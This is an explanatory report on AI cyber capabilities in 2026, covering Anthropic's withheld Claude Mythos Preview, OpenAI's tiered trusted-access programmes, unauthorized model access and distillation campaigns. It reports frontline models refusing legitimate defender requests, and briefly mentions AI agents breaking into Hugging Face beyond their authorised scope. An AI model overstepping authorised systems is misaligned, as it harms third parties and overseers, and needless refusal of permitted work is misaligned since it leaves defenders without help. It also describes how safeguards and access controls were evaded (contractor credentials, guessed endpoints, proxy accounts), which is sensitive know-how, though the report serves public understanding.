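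## Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview and gives it to chosen defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws. It withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software before other developers had similar models. About 150 more joined from June. The model found flaws much faster than people could repair them. By November, open-source maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

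### The decision and the partners

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic intended to release models of this class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards on a less capable model first. In May it acknowledged that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards.

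The organisations that joined from June were based in more than 15 countries, and many supplied power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). New partners first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, because each added partner gave outsiders another possible route to the model.

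### How the model found flaws

Anthropic's researchers used a much simpler system than DARPA's contest finalists had built. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). The model read the code, guessed where the flaws might be and ran the program to test its guesses. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the researchers had the model rank the files by how likely each was to contain flaws, then gave each copy of the model a different file. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

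One finding was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When OpenBSD sends data to another computer, that computer reports which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could send a start about two billion bytes from the real position, which overflowed the 32-bit arithmetic that OpenBSD used to compare positions. The comparisons would then place the start both before the gap and after the last byte received. As a result, OpenBSD would delete the only gap on its list and try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, which crashed the machine.

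A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic also had engineers with no security training ask the model to find a way to run code on a machine remotely. They left it working overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning. No novice in the misuse cases of 2025 and 2026 had clearly done anything this hard, although Anthropic's novices were engineers at an AI company.

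### How much better it was than earlier models

The clearest improvement was in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, patched them in the next version. Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to turn those flaws into working exploits and succeeded twice. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and got partway another 29 times. The 181 are successful attempts, not different flaws. The exploits worked against the JavaScript engine on its own, not the whole browser.

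A second test used about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes important open-source software. The researchers ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points, where data enters the code. They graded the worst crash from each run from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the bottom two tiers, one in tier 3, and none in tier 5. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the bottom two tiers, a handful in tiers 3 and 4, and ten in tier 5, all on fully patched software.

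*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) soon gave a more detailed picture by reporting Mythos Preview's results on two academic benchmarks. Both benchmarks give the model a known flaw, so they test its ability to exploit flaws but not to find them.

ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests AI models on 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and has 300 turns to write an exploit. Software then checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to the top level, running any code the attacker chooses. The top level requires escaping a sandbox, a barrier that stops a flaw in V8 from giving access to the rest of the program's memory. Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did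 so under the same conditions, though one did so twice when run with its own proprietary software.

ExploitGym covers 898 patched flaws in open-source projects, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model has two hours to break into a running copy of the software and retrieve a secret, with security protections such as the V8 sandbox switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. Anthropic tested its own models on both benchmarks, though the ExploitBench team checked the results.

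The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, provided more independent evidence. It built a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that the model could take over a small, weakly defended network once it had been given access, but not whether it could take over a well-defended one.

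AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed the same simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as the original Mythos Preview.

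### Why a rule for "cyber models" is hard to write

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to do any of this. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. A rule that defines cyber models by their purpose would therefore have missed it, and the export controls on intrusion software probably would have too.

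A rule based on test results would have covered Mythos Preview, but those results also depend on how a model is tested. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. On ExploitBench, one model reached the top only when run with special software. AISI's two sets of results also came from two versions of the same model, so a new version could cross a legal threshold under the same name.

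The tests also go out of date. Mythos Preview completed AISI's six longest single tasks every time, so those tasks can no longer measure how much better a newer model is. Regulators would need to specify the version, the budget and the surrounding software, and keep writing harder tests. They would also need to choose a threshold that would not eventually cover every good programming assistant.

### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

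Besides giving partners access, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, the model had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The table tracks the flaws rated high or critical.

| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rates the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
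| People check it | 1,752 |
| They confirm that it is real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| They agree that it is high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
| Anthropic reports it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers patch it | 75 |

Some of the 530 came from outside the 1,094, because some maintainers had asked to receive reports before they were checked. Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked reports, including 175 that the model rated high or critical.

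The largest backlog was at the checking stage, where nobody had yet looked at about 4,450 of the severe findings. Six outside security firms did most of the checking, which meant reproducing each flaw, judging its severity and writing a report. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

The next delay was patching, which took maintainers two weeks on average for a severe flaw. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also said that most flaws were still early in the 90-day disclosure window and that it probably did not know about some patches, since maintainers do not always announce them.

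The latest figures are from 2 November, on a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updates. They cover flaws of every severity, so the comparison below uses May totals that do too. Coopersmith (2026) recorded those totals at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
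| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Over those five months, the total reported grew by about 150 a week and the total patched by about 23. The real rate of reporting was somewhat higher, because Anthropic removed duplicates from the November totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Maintainers had not replied to about 1,450 reports. The security firms had checked only a sixth of the suspected flaws.

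Claude's severity ratings make the backlog harder to prioritize. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with 89% of the model's ratings in a sample of 198, but by May reviewers had downgraded about three in ten of the severe flaws they confirmed as real. A maintainer with 20 reports rated urgent may have only ten urgent flaws, and has to read all 20 to find them.

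Companies that repair their own code have patched flaws faster. Anthropic's business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview. The Glasswing partners together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month, but the May update does not give the number they patched.

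### Who stays exposed after a patch

Users who install patches late are most at risk. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call them trailing-edge organisations, which rely on old software, have few security staff and struggle to keep up with updates. There are many of them, and in a UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

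Murphy and Stone argue that most of these organisations have escaped so far because attacks needed skilled people, who were scarce and had better targets. Like Meserole, they expect cheaper attacks to change that. AI also makes patches more useful to attackers. One of the two researchers exploited several serious flaws within hours, using only Claude Sonnet 3.5, the public description of each flaw and the project's record of changes. Every Glasswing patch could therefore help attackers target people who have not installed it.

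This happened well before AI could help. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and caused more than $4 billion in losses. In the same year, the credit agency Equifax installed an urgent patch on most of its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers used it to take records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax had security staff and regular audits, and an earlier audit had recommended automating its patching. AI might have found the missed application by keeping an inventory of the company's software, but a company first has to connect such a tool to its systems, which takes money and time.

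Some users cannot patch a flaw until a manufacturer acts. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed it, but people whose devices contain wolfSSL probably have to wait for the manufacturer's update. After a similar flaw in the OpenSSL library in 2014, such updates took weeks, and some never came because the manufacturer had gone out of business.

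Murphy and Stone wrote before Mythos Preview existed, and much of their argument is a forecast. The 2026 attack on more than 600 poorly secured firewalls is consistent with that forecast. CyberScoop cites a joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP concluding that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

### What withholding the model bought

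Anthropic withheld the model to give defenders time. When it announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, and anyone with access to the model could have looked for the same ones. In June the company expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they eventually did with fuzzing, but warn that the transition may be "tumultuous".

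The time most helped organisations like Mozilla that had staff ready to fix what the model found. It helped volunteers less, and by November they still had thousands of reports to deal with. It was also shorter than Anthropic's forecast suggests, at least in the area AISI tested, where GPT-5.5 soon matched the first version of Mythos Preview.

Some critics doubted that withholding Mythos kept much capability out of public reach. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie point out that the company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

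He may be partly right, because most of the tests measured exploiting flaws rather than finding them. The best public comparison on finding flaws is Mozilla's. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*, an earlier scan with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes, while the Mythos scan found 271 flaws, but Mozilla may have put more effort into the second scan. Anthropic's researchers worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, where its lead over the other models was large, so the case for withholding it does not depend on how much better it is at finding flaws.

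Outsiders also had trouble checking Anthropic's claims, since publishing details of unpatched flaws would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes of its reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document that changes if the document changes, so people can later confirm that Anthropic had written a given report by a given date. Hashes don't show whether a flaw was serious or how often the model was wrong. In April, Garrity's company, VulnCheck, found 40 public vulnerability records that credited Anthropic's researchers, but only one that explicitly credited Glasswing.

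Schneier and Lie particularly wanted to know the rate of false alarms. Anthropic has since reported that, by November, the security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked. But Anthropic hired the firms and had them start with the severe findings, and the figure counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not plan to fix. Garrity reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, got worse results. Of five findings from Mythos, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Epoch AI provides some outside evidence of a wider effect. It found a spike in severe flaws published by 21 major software organisations, and thinks that easier discovery almost certainly explains part of it.

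### Who should choose the defenders

Schneier and Lie accepted that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but objected to a private company deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooked the software in a hospital or a power grid, people who had no say in the decision would suffer the consequences. Organisations had to ask for protection, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that they spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

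Anthropic suggested from the start that an independent body might eventually take over this work, but it has brought in the US government instead. In October it moved the Glasswing members into the top tier of a broader scheme, where it reviews every new applicant with US officials, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Organizations outside this process, such as a hospital in Brazil, have no more say than before.

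The contracts caused another dispute because, until May, they barred partners from sharing what they found with outsiders. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about an urgent risk, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*. Anthropic replied that the partners had asked for confidentiality, and it loosened the terms. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* reports that the new terms also let partners share the tools and code they had developed. Sharing these earlier could have helped defenders who did not have the model, though there was a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret.

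The most lasting complaint is that Anthropic gave too few defenders access. Schneier and Lie wanted it extended to academics and to specialists in areas such as medical devices and industrial control systems, where the model is probably weaker. An attacker with that expertise could make up for the model's weakness, but Anthropic's own staff could not. Wider access would have made leaks and misuse more likely. But Anthropic itself estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, and in June about 200 organisations had them.

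In August Anthropic found a way to help more defenders without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service in which Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scans business customers' own code. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot instruct the model to do anything else, such as write an exploit. This is much safer than open access, but a scan may still reveal flaws in software that many others use, because most companies' code includes open-source libraries. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source projects.

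Since October, independent researchers and open-source maintainers have been able to apply for direct access, but only to the lowest of the three tiers. Anthropic may turn down organisations because of the laws of the country they operate in or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

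## OpenAI grants access by verified identity

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives security professionals models that refuse less of their work. It began in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing with partners it had chosen. OpenAI instead lets people and organisations apply, checks who they are and decides how much access to give them. Applicants who pass the identity check mostly get access to OpenAI's ordinary models. The company reserves its specialised hacking models for a smaller group of approved organisations.

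### Checking the user instead of the request

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that safeguards also interrupt legitimate work, because a request does not reveal its purpose. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes how Anthropic's safeguards blocked a question to Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August many defenders were getting frequent refusals from frontier models.

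OpenAI decided to rely more on verifying users' identities. A week after the Glasswing announcement, it wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred clear criteria, such as identity checks, and planned to automate more of the decisions over time. Axios reports in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) that OpenAI aimed to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

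Most applicants do not need an invitation, which partly answers Schneier and Lie's earlier objection to a company choosing which defenders to help. But OpenAI still writes the criteria and can turn applicants down.

### The three levels of May 2026

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access.

| Level | Who could use it | Intended uses | What stayed blocked |
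|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | General work, including programming | Working exploits and other high-risk requests |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified defenders | Reviewing code, sorting and confirming flaws, analysing malware, checking patches | Stealing credentials, hiding in a network, deploying malware, attacking other people's systems |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A limited group defending critical infrastructure, after stronger checks | Authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks | Malicious or unauthorised activity, and some legitimate requests that the model still refused |

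OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking. An update in June also made it somewhat more capable. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an agent can reproduce known flaws, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

From 1 June, individuals who used the most permissive models had to turn on a stronger login called Advanced Account Security. It replaces passwords and texted codes with passkeys or hardware keys, which work only on the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot collect anything an attacker could use to log in. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing.

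### A hospital asks for proof

Suppose a hospital's patient portal uses React, a common toolkit for building websites. The security team reads about a serious flaw in React and wants proof that it is exploitable before taking the portal offline to patch it, so they ask for a working exploit with instructions. OpenAI published sample answers to a nearly identical request about a real React flaw from December 2025.

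Standard GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat as a possible security risk or declined to write the exploit. When it declined, it offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether the site ran an affected version and rules for finding signs of an attack in the logs. This help may be enough to justify the patch, but it does not prove that the exploit works.

With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit, built a small vulnerable server to test it on and documented both. The hospital would then know that the flaw was exploitable in principle, but its own portal might be configured differently or have a firewall that stopped the attack.

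The next step is to run the exploit on the live portal with a harmless command, such as one that prints the operating system's version. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused to do this and suggested checking the portal's software versions instead. GPT-5.5-Cyber complied, writing a program to look for targets at the web address, try the exploit and record the results. It then tested the program on the vulnerable server.

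OpenAI's sample request gave only a web address and no evidence that the sender had permission to attack it. At this level, protection depends on OpenAI's checks before granting access and its monitoring afterwards. A hospital with the middle level of access would have had to apply again or hire a penetration tester.

### The programme by December 2026

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue reduces refusals on some general-purpose models. Red adds models trained specially for hacking, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

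The tiers differ greatly. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Blue approval therefore made almost no difference to the riskiest requests. The hospital's first request was easier than most of these, but it might also require Red approval. OpenAI now lists writing proof-of-concept exploits under Red, although the middle level covered this in May. SiliconANGLE also reports that Blue does not cover testing whether a newly discovered flaw can be exploited.

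OpenAI released its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a select group of Red customers on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as they had managed with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers within weeks, but at the end of November they still needed separate approval.

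OpenAI has also tightened other rules:

- Individuals can apply only for Blue. In August OpenAI had described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations.
- Since 1 October, individuals have needed a paid plan and a physical security key to keep their access.
- Blue normally reduces refusals only on older models, up to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The newest, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, require Red.
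- Even approved users have to switch the reduced refusals on, according to OpenAI, which will remove the older GPT-5.5-Cyber from its developer interface in February 2027.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, reports the latest user figures: thousands of defenders were using Daybreak across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including defence and law enforcement bodies. The number of organisations could be lower than 2,000 because some may have more than one workspace. Glasswing had about 200 organisations in June.

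### Differential access

Researchers had worked out a theory for programmes like these in 2025, before either began. They call it differential access, which means shaping who can use AI with advanced hacking skills so that defenders benefit more than attackers. The theory gives developers three options, which they can combine:

- **Promote access.** For low-risk abilities, the developer makes the system widely available, possibly by publishing its weights, and may pay for or support defenders' use of it.
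- **Manage access.** For medium-risk abilities, it vets users and gives the more trusted ones fewer restrictions.
- **Deny by default.** For the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would let a small criminal group attack like a state, only a few defenders get access, under close monitoring. In the strictest version, only the developer and governments do.

The choice depends first on what the model can do. Under the theory, the model should be rated on a scale like AISI's, which runs from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. Its highest score in any area should determine how it is treated, because an attacker would use its strongest ability. Safeguards can lower the risk enough to justify a more open option.

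Developers also have to decide what they want to achieve. If the aim is to remove flaws from open-source libraries, for example, maintainers and security researchers should get access first. A model that is good at detecting intrusions would be more useful to a national emergency response team.

The theory's last criterion is the defender's criticality and maturity. Criticality means how much depends on the organisation, and maturity means how well it can protect its access and use the model. The maker of a major operating system scores highly on both. An independent researcher may be less critical but can fix software that many others use.

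Deciding what access hospitals should get is harder because they are critical but often short of security staff. The theory gives such organisations priority, but recommends advanced access only for those that meet basic security standards. It also suggests extra support for them, and early access for the software suppliers and security firms that serve them.

Restricting access also has a drawback under this theory, because attackers may steal a model, build their own or use an open-weight one while legitimate defenders wait for approval. On this view, defenders should therefore get help in some way even when a model is too dangerous for wide release.

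### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

OpenAI and Anthropic started near opposite ends of this scale and have since moved closer together. Glasswing was close to denial by default. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, by contrast, began in April with a single level of access to the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic expanded the program to three tiers and added its Mythos models.

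| Place on the scale | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Promote, with safeguards | Standard models | Generally available models |
| Manage | Daybreak Blue | Defense Access |
| Manage, with stricter checks | Daybreak Red | Red Team Access |
| Near denial by default | GPT-6 Cyber | Specialized Access |

Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and confirming flaws. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Individuals need government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

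Red Team Access covers penetration testing and exploit development. It is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each, and applicants must attest that they carry out background checks. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but was running late in early December because of high demand.

Specialized Access allows up to 25 users per organisation to test systems such as power grids and interbank payments. Every applicant, including a power grid operator, must show that it is authorised to test such systems and that Red Team Access blocks work it needs to do.

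The hospital could probably use Defense Access to confirm the React flaw, but it would need Red Team Access to develop new exploits. If the hospital relies on outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply instead, and the firm needs further approval to work for clients. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, among other things.

Google has a similar programme, Fairwind. According to Shao, it offers vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

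### What identity checks can miss

A verified penetration tester can still attack a company that never hired them. Identity checks may deter this by making the tester easier to trace, but catching it requires monitoring. In its main announcements about the programme from February to September, OpenAI describes no abuse by verified users and gives no count of suspended accounts, so abuse may be rare or just unreported.

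Monitoring also creates a risk for defenders, whose sessions may contain unpatched flaws and clients' secrets. In late October OpenAI began telling Blue users with personal accounts that it would use their data to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some feared they would be training a competitor. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then said that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain data so it can look for misuse.

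Verifying a user's identity does not stop an agent from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of its models' break-in at Hugging Face, to teach it to stay within the systems a user has authorised. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when it gets high-risk requests.

Thieves can also take over verified accounts, much as the French-speaking activist used stolen access keys. Both companies now demand stronger logins. Anthropic makes Defense Access users replace their keys every seven days and will stop accepting such keys from 15 December. These measures make stolen passwords and old keys much less useful, but an intruder who controls an approved user's computer may still be able to use an open session.

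Verification also favours applicants who can easily document their work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Smaller firms without these need at least a year of business registration, two testers with recognised certificates and evidence of recent work. According to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, Anthropic's early approvals favoured people with a public record tied to an organisation. That would put self-taught and pseudonymous researchers at a disadvantage. Applicants also give up some privacy. Techzine reports that Anthropic's identity checks on consumers may involve storing ID scans and facial measurements.

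Access also varies by country. In June OpenAI listed partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions. In September it committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, starting in the US. It planned to extend this to partner countries, which would still leave out most poorer countries. The same month, OpenAI said it would approve every verified government entity for Blue at half price.

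Many likely victims will never apply. Even Hugging Face joined the programme late, though as an AI company it had more reason than most to know about it. A small hospital may have nobody to fill in the form or use the model afterwards. Kale (2026) similarly argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that a vendor's approval does not make a company ready to use AI for security.

OpenAI's best reply is that defenders can benefit without joining. Since June, approved security companies have been able to build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into what they sell, and by September OpenAI's partners offered more than 35 products and services based on its cyber models. OpenAI is also running a pilot with MS-ISAC, a US organisation that shares threat information with thousands of public bodies, including hospitals. The pilot offers both access and training, but is starting with a small group of public-sector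 and water-system defenders. A private hospital would still have to apply for access itself or pay for a partner's service.

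## Theft: unauthorised access, copying by distillation and stolen weights

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public, a few members of a private online forum began using it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed this two weeks later. The group got in through a contractor and could only use the model, which stayed on other people's computers. Some thieves go further and copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Stealing the weights themselves would do the most damage.

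### Two weeks with Mythos Preview

Bloomberg relied on one anonymous person and some documents, and the group backed up the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. It had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

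Bloomberg reported that the group got in using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It also reported that the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier ones, with help from data from a breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the hacking group Lapsus$ had published samples of what it said was Mercor's data, including apparent Slack messages and internal tickets.

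One member of the Discord group told Bloomberg that they were "interested in playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them", according to Information Security Buzz. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that the group used Mythos to build simple websites. SiliconANGLE, however, reports that they avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

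The group had access for at least two weeks and still had it when Bloomberg published, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). O'Brien wrote in June, in *China may have accessed Mythos* (2026), that Anthropic had reportedly discovered the breach after two weeks and cut the group off. It is unclear whether Anthropic's monitoring or Bloomberg's questions alerted the company.

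David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but the public evidence for that is thin. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the White House suspected a China-linked group of using Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how it gained access, and Anthropic said officials had not raised the matter in that month's talks.

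The suspicion may concern a telecom company that had been given access. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said the company had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had revoked its access.

### What each kind of theft gives the thief

| Theft | What the thief gains | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an account | The model's answers, for as long as the access lasts | Check the logs, tighten the safeguards, cut off access |
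| Distillation | A separate model with some of the same abilities | Ban the accounts, which stops further copying |
| Possession of the weights | The whole model, for good | Very little |

If the Discord group had spent its two weeks collecting exploits, it would still have them after the account was cut off. But Anthropic could have looked up which software was at risk and warned the maintainers.

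A thief with the weights can discard the safeguards, as users of open-weight models can. Running a frontier model requires expensive computers, so a hobbyist might get little from the files, but a government or a rich criminal group could afford the hardware. Stolen weights lose some of their value over time because they do not improve when the developer releases a better model.

### The distillation campaigns

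Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this restriction. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 each.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive ones |
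| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

The companies bought access from proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. A single request might look like an ordinary question from an analyst, so Anthropic looked for tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt across many accounts.

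DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced worked examples for training another model. It also had Claude grade answers against criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, where a model practises a task and learns from its scores. MiniMax was still distilling Claude when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours it had redirected nearly half its requests to that model.

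Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, account details and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, but its public description does not include enough data for outsiders to check the attribution.

OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distillation that February in a memo to a House committee, according to Mahmood (2026). In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks (Euronext, 2026). That is nearly twice as many exchanges as in the three earlier campaigns combined.

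In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused all four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction. The agencies' backing makes the accusations more credible, though they may have relied partly on the American companies' own data.

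The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed reported the story, and Alibaba did not immediately respond in June. The Chinese government has been more forthcoming:

- In April its embassy in Washington objected to "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies", according to Michigan Public (2026).
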